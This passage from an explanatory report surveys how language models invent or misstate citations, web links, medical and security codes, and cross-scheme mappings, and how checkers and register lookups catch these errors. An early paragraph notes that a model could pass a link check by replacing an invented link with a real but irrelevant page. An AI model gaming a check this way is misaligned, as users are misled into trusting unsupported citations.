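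These figures leave out links that the program could not classify, often because a site blocked it or demanded payment. Such links made up 10% to 20% of all links the three larger models proposed. Rao and colleagues used a real browser to open 600 unclassified links from an earlier run, and found that 11% were dead and the rest led to a working site. So most of the unclassified links probably work, but the true share of dead links is likely above 1% for at least some of the models.

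The loop also rewards a model for finding a page that loads, whether or not the page supports the claim. A model could pass the check by replacing an invented link with a real but irrelevant one. The experiment did not measure how often this happened.

### What pointers guarantee

Pointers prevent invented links. WebGPT, a 2021 system from OpenAI, is an early example. It could cite only pages it had opened, so it could not invent a link.

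Anthropic's *Citations* documentation describes a current feature of its Claude models that links statements in an answer to supporting passages. A developer sends Claude a set of documents, and software splits them into sentences. As Claude writes its answer, it uses a standard format to mark the passages that support each statement. Software converts these marks into locations, such as a document number and a range of characters or pages, and copies the quoted text from the document. In Anthropic's example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." When Claude answers that the grass is green, the citation points to the first 20 characters.

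As of May 2026, the documentation described these citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". This guarantees only that the cited passage exists, that it was among the documents the model received, and that the quotation matches it. A title printed with the citation comes from the developer's records, so the model can't garble it, although the records may be wrong. The same approach can work for codes if the model has to choose from a list of real candidates.

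But a valid pointer does not guarantee that the claim is true. In the fictional example of Article 12, the assistant could say that the regulator maps the article to S-4.2 and point to the consultant's table. The pointer would be valid, but the claim about the regulator would be false. A valid pointer also does not show that a source is current or binding. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Law* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about legal retrieval in general.

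The guarantee also covers only the citations that the feature produces. The model can still name a nonexistent report in an ordinary sentence or make a claim with no citation. The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Citations* explains how to extract values from a document, one per line, with a citation for each. It tells developers to check that every field has a value and at least one citation, because the system guarantees neither. It also warns that if a prompt asks only for JSON, a common format for passing data between programs, the answer may contain few or no citations. Developers who want machine-readable codes are likely to write such a prompt.

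### Real cases, false claims

Legal research tools can go wrong even when their links are real. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three products that search the databases of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant American legal publishers. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The researchers wrote 202 questions, registered them publicly before the test, ran them between March and May 2024, and graded the answers by hand.

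An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. An answer counted as incomplete if the tool declined to respond or gave a correct answer without the necessary citations.

| Tool | Accurate (%) | Incomplete (%) | Hallucinated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 |

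Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI all hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without search. But Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI also answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and the answers they gave were not significantly more trustworthy. Ask Practical Law AI gave many incomplete answers because its collection was small, holding only practical guides by the publisher's own lawyers. It gave 17 hallucinated answers for every 20 accurate ones, even though its overall hallucination rate was about as low as that of Lexis+ AI.

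Many of the errors counted in these rates involved real cases, so *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* misdescribes the range of 17% to 33% as the share of responses with "fabricated citations". When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered *Luther v. Locke*. That case exists and the link worked, but another judge wrote the opinion. Westlaw's tool repeatedly reported the opposite of what a court had decided. The researchers consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a reader has to open the case and understand it to notice them.

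They also noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool wrote the statement first, then added citations in a second pass, leaving out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, a filter meant to keep out bad sources removed the citation that would have exposed the error.

The audit is out of date because both companies have released newer products. The later test by Vals AI, which used answers collected in July 2025, covered three other legal products and ChatGPT with web search. The legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. The legal products scored 6 points higher for the quality of their cited sources, which suggests that a specialised database helps more with finding good authorities than with answering correctly. But neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part,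 vendors could withdraw before publication, and Vals AI did not report a hallucination rate. The results therefore can't show whether the products from the 2024 audit have improved.

Court records show that errors persist, but not how common they are. According to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026), in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw product. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a case from October 2026 in which a person who wrote several court filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Better figures may be slow to arrive because, as *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes, evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the products change quickly, and each one covers particular tools on particular tasks.

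## Invented codes, classifications and mappings

Codes are easier to imitate than court cases because they are short and follow a fixed pattern. They are also easier to check, because a lookup in the register shows whether a code exists. But a lookup doesn't show whether a real code is the right one, or whether anyone has officially mapped it to a code in another system.

### What a code's form reveals

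In some registers, a code has no connection to its meaning. According to SNOMED International's *SCTID Representation*, the digits of a SNOMED CT code reveal nothing about the clinical concept it identifies. SNOMED International's *Item-Identifier Digits* warns that the meaning can be found only by looking up the whole number in a published release. A model without a copy of the register can therefore give the right code reliably only if it has memorised it. ICD-10-CM codes are more systematic, since each further character narrows the diagnosis, so a model can get the start of a code right and guess the rest.

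Many registers add a check digit, a final digit that anyone can calculate from the others. One of them is LOINC, a register of laboratory tests and other clinical measurements. Its code 787-2 stands for the average volume of a patient's red blood cells, which doctors abbreviate as MCV. The steps in LOINC's documentation show whether the final 2 is correct:

1. Remove the check digit, which leaves 787.
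2. Counting from the right, take the digits in odd positions (7 and 7), write them as one number and double it: 77 × 2 = 154.
3. Put the digit in the even position (8) in front: 8154.
4. Add up the digits: 8 + 1 + 5 + 4 = 18.
5. Subtract the result from the next multiple of 10: 20 − 18 = 2.

The answer matches, so 787-2 is well formed, whereas 787-3 would fail. But a random final digit is right one time in ten, so some invented codes will pass. A code can also pass and have the wrong meaning. For example, 33728-7 passes the same test, but it stands for the maximum size of a tumour. And 14 real LOINC codes fail because of known errors in the register. The check digit is a quick first filter, but codes still need to be looked up in the register.

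SNOMED CT uses a more elaborate method that replaces the arithmetic with lookup tables. According to SNOMED International's *Check digit computation*, it catches every single-digit error and every swap of two neighbouring digits. The designers meant it to catch mistakes people make when typing or copying a real code, but it also exposes most codes that a model makes up entirely.

Asking a model whether a code is real is no substitute for these checks. Lee and Lindsey (2024), in *Can Large Language Models abstract Medical Coded Language?*, gave eight models lists of real ICD codes mixed with fake ones, some made by changing a real code's last character. They asked the models to name the conditions for the real codes only. Seven supplied names for all the fakes, and GPT-4 skipped about 36% of them. The models tested are from January 2024 and long out of date.

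### How often models invent SNOMED CT codes

In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked three more recent models, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to find the medical terms in 68 hospital discharge summaries and give each term's SNOMED CT code. The other 204 summaries in the data set served to train another system. All three models now have stronger successors.

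The researchers compared four set-ups:

- **End to end:** The model found each term, gave its position in the text by counting characters, and wrote its code.
- **Mention:** The model quoted each term and said which occurrence it meant, such as the third "chest", so it did not have to count characters.
- **Exact phrases:** The researchers supplied the terms in batches of 50, and the model only had to write the codes.
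- **Retrieval:** The model quoted the terms, software found five candidate codes for each, and the model chose among them.

A code counted as nonexistent if the March 2025 US edition of SNOMED CT did not contain it. The table gives nonexistent codes as a share of all the codes a model wrote and as a share of its distinct codes. If a model writes one real code nine times and one fake code once, these shares are 10% and 50%. The last column gives the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's codes that match the reference answers) with recall (the share of the reference answers that the model found).

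| Set-up | Model | Nonexistent, all codes (%) | Nonexistent, distinct codes (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End to end | GPT-5.2 | 12.2 | 19.5 | 16.3 |
| End to end | Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6 | 42.2 | 2.6 |
| End to end | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.8 | 55.0 | 1.8 |
| Mention | GPT-5.2 | 13.6 | 28.3 | 55.4 |
| Mention | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9 | 24.9 | 61.2 |
| Mention | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.8 | 34.5 | 44.1 |
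| Exact phrases | GPT-5.2 | 14.3 | 38.2 | – |
| Exact phrases | Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6 | 34.5 | – |
| Exact phrases | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3 | 52.5 | – |
| Retrieval | GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 18.7 |
| Retrieval | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 22.6 |
| Retrieval | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 22.1 |

All three models produced a larger share of nonexistent codes when given the exact phrases than in the mention set-up, even though the phrases left them with less to do. Compared with the end-to-end set-up, GPT-5.2 did worse on both measures, Opus did slightly better on one and clearly better on the other, and Sonnet's results were mixed.

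Differences between the prompts may explain this. The exact-phrase prompt required a numeric code for every phrase and offered no way to decline. The mention prompt had no "no code" option either, but the model could leave out a term. The other two prompts told the model to write 000000000 if it found no suitable code. That option did not prevent invented codes, since 12% to 19% of the codes in the end-to-end set-up were still nonexistent. Born and colleagues do not report how often the models used the option, and they did not try adding it to the exact-phrase prompt, so the explanation remains untested.

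Many of the invented codes were for terms that do have a real code. The terms given the most invented codes were mostly abbreviations for routine blood tests, such as MCV, MCH and RDW. When the models chose the terms themselves, at least half of the 100 terms with the most nonexistent codes had a valid code somewhere in the reference answers.

These abbreviations are common in hospital notes, which fits another result. Born and colleagues estimated how often each concept occurs in 100,000 discharge summaries and found almost no correlation with how often the models invented a code for it (−0.04, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). This is weak evidence against the theory that models invent facts they have rarely seen, because the theory concerns training text and hospital notes are mostly private. Doctors also write "MCV" rather than its SNOMED CT number, so a concept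 can be common in notes even if its code is rare in training text. The study did not measure how often the codes appear in training text. It did find slightly more invention for more specific concepts (a correlation of 0.09), perhaps because their codes appear there less often.

### Malformed, retired and foreign codes

Born and colleagues write in their conclusion that roughly a third of the erroneous codes were malformed, meaning they broke the rules for forming a SNOMED CT code. The share is much higher in their tables. For Claude Opus in the mention set-up, 24.94% of distinct codes were nonexistent and 24.80% were malformed. Malformed codes made up 96% to 99% of the nonexistent codes for every model and set-up without retrieval. The tables are probably right, since they also write in the main text that nearly all the malformed codes had wrong check digits. A program could therefore have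 rejected almost all the nonexistent codes without consulting the register.

That share is higher than the roughly 90% that random final digits would produce. One possible reason is that some invented numbers with a correct check digit happened to belong to real concepts and so did not count as nonexistent.

Without retrieval, 3.6% to 4.7% of the distinct codes were retired, meaning they were still in the register but marked as inactive. The figures for nonexistent codes seem to exclude retired ones, since GPT-5.2 with retrieval had no nonexistent codes but 0.57% retired ones. A register check therefore has to cover a code's status as well as its presence.

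The models also confused SNOMED CT with other systems. GPT-5.2 in particular tended to write LOINC codes despite the instructions. For MCV, it sometimes gave 787-2, which has the right meaning but is from the wrong system, and sometimes 33728-7, the code for tumour size. Both codes pass LOINC's check-digit test.

A subtler error was mixing codes from different extensions, which are sets of extra SNOMED CT codes that countries and companies issue for their own use. Without retrieval, each model used 2 to 10 extensions, depending on the set-up. Even Claude Opus in the exact-phrase set-up, which used only two, combined codes from Britain's National Health Service with codes from Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare company. These codes are genuine, but a hospital that uses a different edition may be unable to interpret them. The models also produced about a dozen extension numbers that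 nobody has registered.

### The price of choosing from a list

Retrieval almost eliminated invented codes. Claude Opus produced one nonexistent code, for "leptomeningeal enhancement", and Claude Sonnet produced one for "foot drop". This was possible only because the models wrote out the code they chose instead of giving its position in the list.

But the F1 scores fell to 19–23%, from 44–61% in the mention set-up. Precision fell more than recall, from about 70% to between 16% and 20%, although Born and colleagues describe the change as a loss of recall. So at least four in five codes were now real but wrong by the study's reference answers.

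Much of the problem probably lies in the search. It compared the quoted term, without its context, with the full official names of SNOMED CT concepts, and "MCV" doesn't look much like any of them. If the right code is not among the five candidates, the model can only pick a wrong one or decline. The researchers kept the number of candidates at five and did not try to optimise the search, so a better search might give much better results. They also do not report how often the right code was among the candidates, which would show whether the errors came from the search or the model.

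The size of the trade-off also depends on the measure. Another score in the study compares the stretches of text that the model and the reference assign to each concept. Retrieval scored 12–15% on this measure, and the mention set-up scored 5–9%. With partial credit for codes with a similar meaning, retrieval rose to 41–45% and the mention set-up to 17–27%. Many of the wrong codes were therefore near misses, such as codes that were slightly too broad.

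The accuracy figures need some caution because all seven researchers work for Emtelligent, six of them exclusively, and the company sells a competing system for the same task. They used a commercial coding engine to produce most of the reference answers, then removed the 13% that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, marked as wrong. They acknowledge that this favours their own product. The rates of nonexistent codes avoid this problem because they depend only on the published register.

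A system limited to a list of candidate codes can still be accurate. KIRI, an open-source program that works from a dictionary of terms, reached an F1 score of 78% and produced no nonexistent codes, because it can only choose codes in its vocabulary. However, it was trained on the other 204 summaries, which the language models were not given, and this gave it an advantage.

### Two safeguards and their common gap

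If a model does write codes freely, software can check them afterwards. Yu (2025), in *Hybrid-Code v2*, describes a system that does this for ICD-10-CM. A small medical language model, BioMistral-7B, and a table of known terms propose codes for a patient's record, and the system keeps a code only if it passes five checks:

1. The code is in the official register.
2. The record contains evidence for it.
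3. The record does not deny the condition, as in "no evidence of pulmonary embolism".
4. The condition is current and not just part of the patient's history.
5. The code does not conflict with another one under the official exclusion rules.

The first check blocks every nonexistent code, but it lets through real codes for the wrong disease, which only the other four checks can catch. Three of those four rely on rules of thumb about wording and similarity, so they reduce such errors without eliminating them. Yu, who works for a healthcare software company, puts the share of wrong codes in the final output at about 12%.

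The system's design is more convincing than its reported results, which are inconsistent. The abstract gives the system's precision as 92%, but the results table gives 88%. In the same table, 92% of GPT-4's codes are correct and another 9% do not exist, which adds up to 101%. Yu also reports that 8% of codes do not exist when the third check is switched off, although the first check should have removed all such codes.

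*Synthetic Hospital* uses a cascade, in which each step handles the cases the previous one could not resolve. The language model Kimi 2.5 suggested ICD-10-CM codes for 53,746 mentions of a diagnosis. The software accepted a suggested code if it was in the register and specific enough for billing (83.2% of mentions). Otherwise it looked for a code whose official description matched the name of the diagnosis exactly (0.2%) or was at least 70% similar (4.3%). If that failed, it kept the model's suggestion with a warning flag (7.3%). The remaining 5.0% had no code to keep, so the software left them uncoded.

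The last step is a simple form of abstention, and it is better than forcing a code onto every diagnosis. The flagged codes are riskier because some may be real categories that are too broad for billing, others may not exist, and anyone who ignores the flag will treat them all as valid. After the researchers merged repeated mentions, 14.6% of the distinct diagnoses carried a flagged code.

The larger gap is at the first step, which never compares the code with the diagnosis. If the model suggested C61, the code for prostate cancer, for constipation, the software would accept it because C61 is a real code. The later steps compare names, but only for suggestions that failed the first step.

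Comparing names would expose an error that obvious, but not a subtler one. In the benchmark's main example, the cascade assigns E11.01 to a man with diabetes, very high blood sugar and confusion. In ICD-10-CM, that code is for cases with a coma, while E11.00 is for cases without one. The paper describes confusion but no coma, so E11.00 may well be the better choice. Both codes are in the register and their descriptions are almost identical, so choosing between them requires reading the record.

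### Links between two schemes

Looking up codes in a register can't expose an invented mapping between them, since both codes may be real. Checking the mapping requires a list of the official links between codes, and often no complete list exists.

The clearest measurements come from computer security. CVE is a public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of the techniques attackers use. Defenders can link the two to see what an attacker could do with a given flaw. In *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) collected the links MITRE's analysts had made by hand for 1,207 vulnerabilities and tested how well language models could reproduce some of them.

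The best model tested, Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters, was run on 121 vulnerabilities. Software discarded any technique not in the ATT&CK catalogue, so every remaining link joined two real entries. Only 43% of the model's links matched the analysts', and it found 36% of the links the analysts had made, for an F1 score of 0.39. The scoring was lenient, since it ignored differences between variants of the same technique. If an assistant had presented these links as MITRE's own, more than half would have been invented mappings.

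Some of these links may still be good. Experts disagree about these mappings too, and Bonhomme and Dulaunoy consider 0.39 to be within the usual range of agreement between analysts. A link can be a reasonable professional judgement without being official, so the researchers record the source of every link in their data. Their public website shows suggestions from a smaller specialised model and labels them as unverified and AI-generated. *SMSI* (2026), a system for finding security risks in software-controlled machinery, similarly treats every inferred link from CVE to ATT&CK as a hypothesis to check.

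Software can also produce unofficial links without a language model by chaining official ones. One official table links types of software weakness to attack patterns, and another links those patterns to ATT&CK techniques. CVE2CAPEC starts with each vulnerability's type of weakness and uses these tables to find attack patterns and then techniques. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined its results for 39,156 vulnerabilities from 2024. Of those that received any technique, half received eight or more, and 53% received the same technique, which involves tricking a computer into running the wrong program.

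Most vulnerabilities have no plausible connection to that technique. The chain goes wrong because each table is broad. For example, one flaw let attackers plant malicious code in a web page. Its general type led to 48 attack patterns, and those led to techniques unrelated to the flaw. Every step used an official link, but nobody had issued a link from the first code to the last. An assistant that retrieves both tables could make the same mistake and cite a genuine source for each step.

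Even a direct official mapping may be only approximate. When Yu converted older ICD-9 codes to ICD-10-CM with the US government's own tables, only 24.3% had an exact equivalent and 72.8% had an approximate one. Some official tables also mark codes that have no counterpart. An assistant that reports an approximate link as exact misstates the official mapping.

Models' wrong mappings tend to look sensible. In *OAEI-LLM-T*, Qiang, Taylor and colleagues (2025) tested ten models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, on matching terms between ontologies (structured vocabularies of a subject). In a test with human and mouse anatomy, very few of the incorrect matches were plainly false. Most were debatable or too specific, as when a model matches "chair" with "session chair" instead of "chairman". GPT-4o, one of the models tested, classified the errors, so the proportions are uncertain.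 Qiang and colleagues also warn that the expert reference mappings can be faulty, so a mismatch is not always the model's error.

There is little evidence on invented links. Both experiments measured agreement with a reference mapping, but neither recorded how often an assistant falsely claims that a responsible body issued a link. Neither covered customs tariff codes or compliance controls (the numbered measures that organisations take to meet a law or standard).

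Assistants may have trouble with compliance controls. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) criticises most existing mappings between rules for AI because they match individual controls but neglect differences in legal status, which help determine when a mapping "silently fails". The registers can also be hard to consult. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) links its security advice to 17 outside frameworks, but marks the control numbers from one of them, the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, as unverified because the standard is behind a paywall and the numbers come from secondary summaries. An assistant that has only such summaries can copy a control number but can't confirm that the number exists or what the control requires.

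## Checking that a reference is real and supports the claim

Checking a citation means finding out whether the cited source exists and, if it does, whether it supports the claim. A program can do much of the first check by comparing the reference with bibliographic databases. The second requires a person or a language model to read the source.

### Looking up a reference

A typical checker splits the reference into fields such as title, authors, journal, year and DOI. It then searches several databases, since none covers everything, and compares the closest record with the reference field by field. It should report a match, a mismatch or an inconclusive result.

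Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, checked 69,557 references from ten models using software that searched Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar and gave the best record a score out of 100. The title was worth 60 points, the authors 20 and the year 20. The software compared titles by dividing the number of words they shared by the number of distinct words across both titles.

Suppose a model cites "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" as "ImageNet Classification Using Deep Neural Networks", with the right authors and year. The two titles contain eight different words between them and share five, so the title scores 37.5 points and the whole reference 77.5. Naser treats scores of 80 or more as confirmed, scores from 65 to 79 as probable, and lower scores as hallucinated, so this reference is probable, just short of confirmed. By the same weights,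 a reference with the exact title and year but entirely invented authors scores 80 and is confirmed.

A single score doesn't show which field of a reference is wrong, so a reader can't tell whether to correct the year or remove a citation to a paper that doesn't exist. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) introduces CiteTracer, a checker that compares each field separately and classifies references as real, potential or hallucinated. Its developers added the "potential" category because existing checkers had no verdict for unresolved evidence.

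### Why a missing record proves little

A register of codes is meant to be complete, so a code missing from it is almost certainly invalid. But no database lists every publication, and no archive holds every web page. Research Information's *The fake citation landscape* warns that translations and articles in less accessible journals are hard to check. Even a well-indexed paper can seem to be missing if the checker misreads the reference in a PDF. Compton (2026), in *Broken citation or academic misconduct?*, lists other innocent causes of broken references, including reference managers, publishers' metadata, indexing systems and broken DOI links.

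A reference can have a working identifier and still be false. Research Information gives the example of a false reference to an article on thyroid ultrasound that has a real DOI. For a journal article, the magazine recommends opening the volume and issue given in the reference. If the article is not there, the reference is wrong, regardless of how complete the databases are.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* summarises two large audits that treat missing records in opposite ways. One of them, the *Lancet* study, checked 97.1 million references with a DOI or a PubMed number (an entry's identifier in the main biomedical database). It counted a reference as fabricated only if the identifier's record did not match the reference and the title was missing from the major databases. It found 4,046 fabricated references, about 0.004% of those checked.

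Zhao and colleagues instead searched by title alone. They measured how many titles had no match before language models were widely used, treated this as the baseline caused by database gaps and parsing errors, and attributed only the later increase to hallucination. For 2025, they estimated about 147,000 hallucinated references across four archives, with rates from 0.21% at bioRxiv to 1.91% at SSRN. Their rate for PubMed Central, the archive the *Lancet* study used, was 0.27%.

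The periods differ, but not by enough to explain such a large gap. The *Lancet* study could not detect a fabricated reference that had no identifier. Zhao and colleagues could detect these, but their method can't show which unmatched references are fake, and anything else that made titles harder to match after 2023 would raise their estimate.

### How the threshold changes the result

Naser's audit shows how much the results depend on a checker's criteria for accepting a reference. Naser asked ten models for papers on 101 topics in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and Mistral Small 3. None had web search, and all are older or smaller than today's best models.

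If everything scoring below 80 points counts as hallucinated, the overall rate is 41.7%, ranging from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. With the cutoff at 65 points, the overall rate falls to 17.4%, and the models range from 9.3% to 23.8%. The ranking also changes, with Llama 4 Maverick moving from fourth to second and Kimi K2.5 from sixth to last.

The lower figures are probably more accurate. Naser had GPT-4.1 mini search the web for 225 of the references, 75 from each group. It found all 75 confirmed references, 71 of the probable ones and 8 of the hallucinated ones. If those results hold for the whole collection, about 60% of the references that Naser counted as hallucinated in the main analysis were real papers, many of them with faulty details.

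Even the overall hallucination rate of 41.7% is hard to interpret, because the audit included more than one kind of task. By the strict standard, the models hallucinated 55.0% of references when asked for "seminal" papers and 74.1% when asked for recent ones. The overall rate is probably lower because it also includes prompts in which the models picked papers from a supplied list and had little need to invent any.

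Naser also reports that 3,030 answers contained no references when the prompts told the models not to cite any papers. Naser concludes that models hallucinate references only when someone requests them, but the result shows only that the models followed the instruction. It does not show what they would do without it.

### Clues in the reference itself

Naser also trained a classifier to spot hallucinated references from their text alone. It uses 27 features, such as the length of the title, the number of authors and whether the DOI has a valid format. The references labelled as hallucinated had slightly fewer authors on average (1.81 against 2.07), and 5% contained "et al.", compared with 22% of the confirmed ones.

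Researchers often rate such a classifier by its AUC (area under the curve). The classifier gives every reference a suspicion score, and the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated reference scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. A classifier that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that always ranks the hallucinated reference higher has an AUC of 1.

Naser's best classifier reached 0.876 on references from models it had seen in training. Naser then trained it on references from nine models and tested it on those from the tenth, repeating this for each model. The average fell to 0.834, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o mini. A classifier trained on older models may therefore do much worse on a new one.

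The labels are a bigger problem, because many of the "hallucinated" references were probably real papers. The classifier therefore learned to predict whether a reference would score 80 in the lookup, which is not quite the same as whether the paper exists. It may also have learned to recognise references that the models copied from the supplied lists. If those lists shortened long author lists to "et al.", for example, the abbreviation would be a sign of copying. Naser proposes the classifier as a first filter and estimates that it could eliminate 40% to 60% of database lookups.

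Agreement between models is another clue that a reference is real. Of the titles that only one model cited, 16.5% matched a database record, compared with 95.6% of those that three or more models cited. Repeating a prompt gives a similar clue. Of the references that a model gave in only one of three runs, 28.6% matched, compared with 88.9% of those it gave at least twice. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that invented titles mostly change from run to run.

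The supplied lists may have inflated these figures too, because models that choose from the same list of real papers will often pick the same ones. Keeping only the references that several models share will also discard real but little-known work, since the models' choices overlap most on famous papers.

### A checker built from several agents

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several agents, programs that each do one part of the job using language models or search tools. The first agent extracts the reference's fields from the PDF. The second looks for the reference among those the system has already verified. If it isn't there, another agent searches the web, and a judge, Gemini 3 Flash, compares the reference with the pages found. If the judge does not accept the reference, a further agent fetches records from sources such as Google Scholar and publishers'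 sites, and the judge decides again.

The judge allows for small differences in how authors' names are written and between a preprint and its published version. Otherwise, it labels a reference "fake" if even one field is inconsistent. Many of these fakes would therefore count as real works with wrong details under the definitions used so far. The system also has no verdict for unresolved cases, so a real work that it can't find counts as fake.

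The memory could let errors through. It accepts a reference without any search if the similarity between the reference's numerical representation and that of a verified one is above 0.92, where 1 means the two point in exactly the same direction. A reference with one wrong author might well be that similar to the correct version. Shi and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

They tested the system on 3,356 references from real manuscripts, 467 of which were faulty. They compared it with general-purpose models and with GPTZero, a commercial detection service.

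| Checker | Faulty references caught (%) | Sound references flagged (%) | Flags that were right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 95.1 | 5.2 | 74.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2 | 14.3 | 46.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.7 | 26.2 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.4 | 47.7 | 21.0 |
| GPTZero | 72.4 | 47.0 | 19.9 |

Three open models, from the Qwen, Llama and Mixtral families, caught at most about half of the faulty references. CiteAudit did far better than any of its rivals, but the comparison may have been unfair to the general-purpose models. When Shi and colleagues tried some of them through their web interfaces, the models did not reliably search even when told to. A model that judges a reference from memory is doing a different and much harder task. All of these models also have stronger successors.

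A second test set contained 3,586 real references and 2,500 fakes, which the researchers made by altering real ones. They replaced key words in titles, added or removed authors, and changed journals, years or DOIs. They argue that this set reflects real errors well, because GPTZero caught 72.4% of the faulty references in both sets.

Results on a test set of artificial fakes are a poor guide to how often a checker will raise false alarms on real manuscripts. GPTZero wrongly flagged 17.4% of the sound references in the artificial set and 47.0% in the real one. GPT-5.2's false alarm rate rose from 0% to 47.7%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 93.8% to 26.2%.

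### Why half of the flags can be wrong

Even an accurate checker can raise many false alarms if most references are real. Suppose 100 of 2,000 references (5%) are fabricated. A checker that catches 90% of the fabricated references and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones will flag 90 fabricated references and 95 real ones. Only 90 of its 185 flags, or about 49%, are correct.

CiteAudit has almost exactly this accuracy. About three quarters of its flags were right in the test because 14% of the references there were faulty. If 5% were faulty, about 49% of its flags would be right at the same error rates. Fabricated references are rarer still in published work. Zhao and colleagues estimated rates of 1.91% for SSRN and 0.27% for PubMed Central. At those rates, 26% of the example checker's flags would be right for SSRN and fewer than 5% for PubMed Central.

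The AUC does not reveal this problem, because it compares one fabricated reference with one real one, however rare the fabricated ones are.

The checker in the example is still useful. A person who checks its flags examines 185 references instead of 2,000, and only 10 of the other 1,815 are fabricated. But an assistant that automatically deleted every flagged reference would delete more real references than fabricated ones.

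A second checker with the same error rates could re-examine the flagged references. If its mistakes were independent of the first checker's, it would flag 81 of the fabricated references again and about five of the real ones, so about 94% of the remaining flags would be right. But checkers often search the same databases, so both are likely to miss the same obscure book.

### What current tools can do

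*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, a position paper from July 2026 by Fidan Badalova and Philipp Mayr of the German research institute GESIS, compares five available tools. Badalova and Mayr checked 104 references from three documents by hand and found problems in 33. Some could not be verified, while others had errors such as a wrong title, author or DOI. The researchers then ran each tool on the references.

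| Tool | Problems caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Flags that were right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47 |

RefChecker missed only one problem but flagged half of the sound references. HalluCiteChecker, which Sakai and colleagues built, raised the fewest false alarms but missed almost half of the problems. It searches only local copies of three databases, which mainly cover computing, language technology and the other subjects on arXiv.

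The results would be much worse on a typical reference list, since almost a third of the references in this test had problems. If only 5% did, between 5% and 11% of each tool's flags would be correct at the same error rates. But the test was small, and 26 of the 33 problems came from one document. HalRef is designed for papers formatted for one group of conferences, which may partly explain its poor result.

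Badalova and Mayr trace the errors mainly to misread PDFs, sensitivity to reference formatting, gaps in the databases and limits on automated access to them. They recommend checking every flagged reference by hand. They also warn against using detectors of AI-written text, because these do not check whether a reference exists.

Several flags can be more informative than one. Sakai and colleagues observe that false alarms from parsing errors or strict title matching rarely occur several times in a row. A false accusation can be serious because, according to Tay, arXiv now imposes one-year bans for hallucinated references and other obvious signs that nobody checked a model's output.

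### Testing whether the source supports the claim

*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) deliberately includes a false citation, which it discloses at the end. It cites Shakespeare's *Sonnets* as evidence that citations increase readers' trust. The *Sonnets* exist, so any tool that only checks that references exist should accept the citation.

This kind of error matters most for assistants that search a database of real papers. Tay tested 100 references from academic search tools and found that the tools almost never invent a source. The remaining errors were small mistakes in the reference details, which the tools inherited from their databases, and real papers cited for claims they do not support.

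The usual way to find such citations is an entailment check. A passage entails a claim if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. A language model receives the claim and the cited passage, then classifies the passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. The citation is justified only if the passage supports the claim.

Checking one claim at a time is best because a sentence can be partly right. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) criticises methods that give one verdict for a whole answer, since a user also needs to know which part is unsupported. Its proposed method tries to link each claim to specific evidence in the retrieved text, which often runs to dozens of sentences.

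In the fictional example of Article 12, the assistant might write: "The regulator maps Article 12, which requires firms to record who has used their systems, to control S-4.2." This sentence contains two claims:

1. Article 12 requires firms to record who has used their systems.
2. The regulator maps Article 12 to S-4.2.

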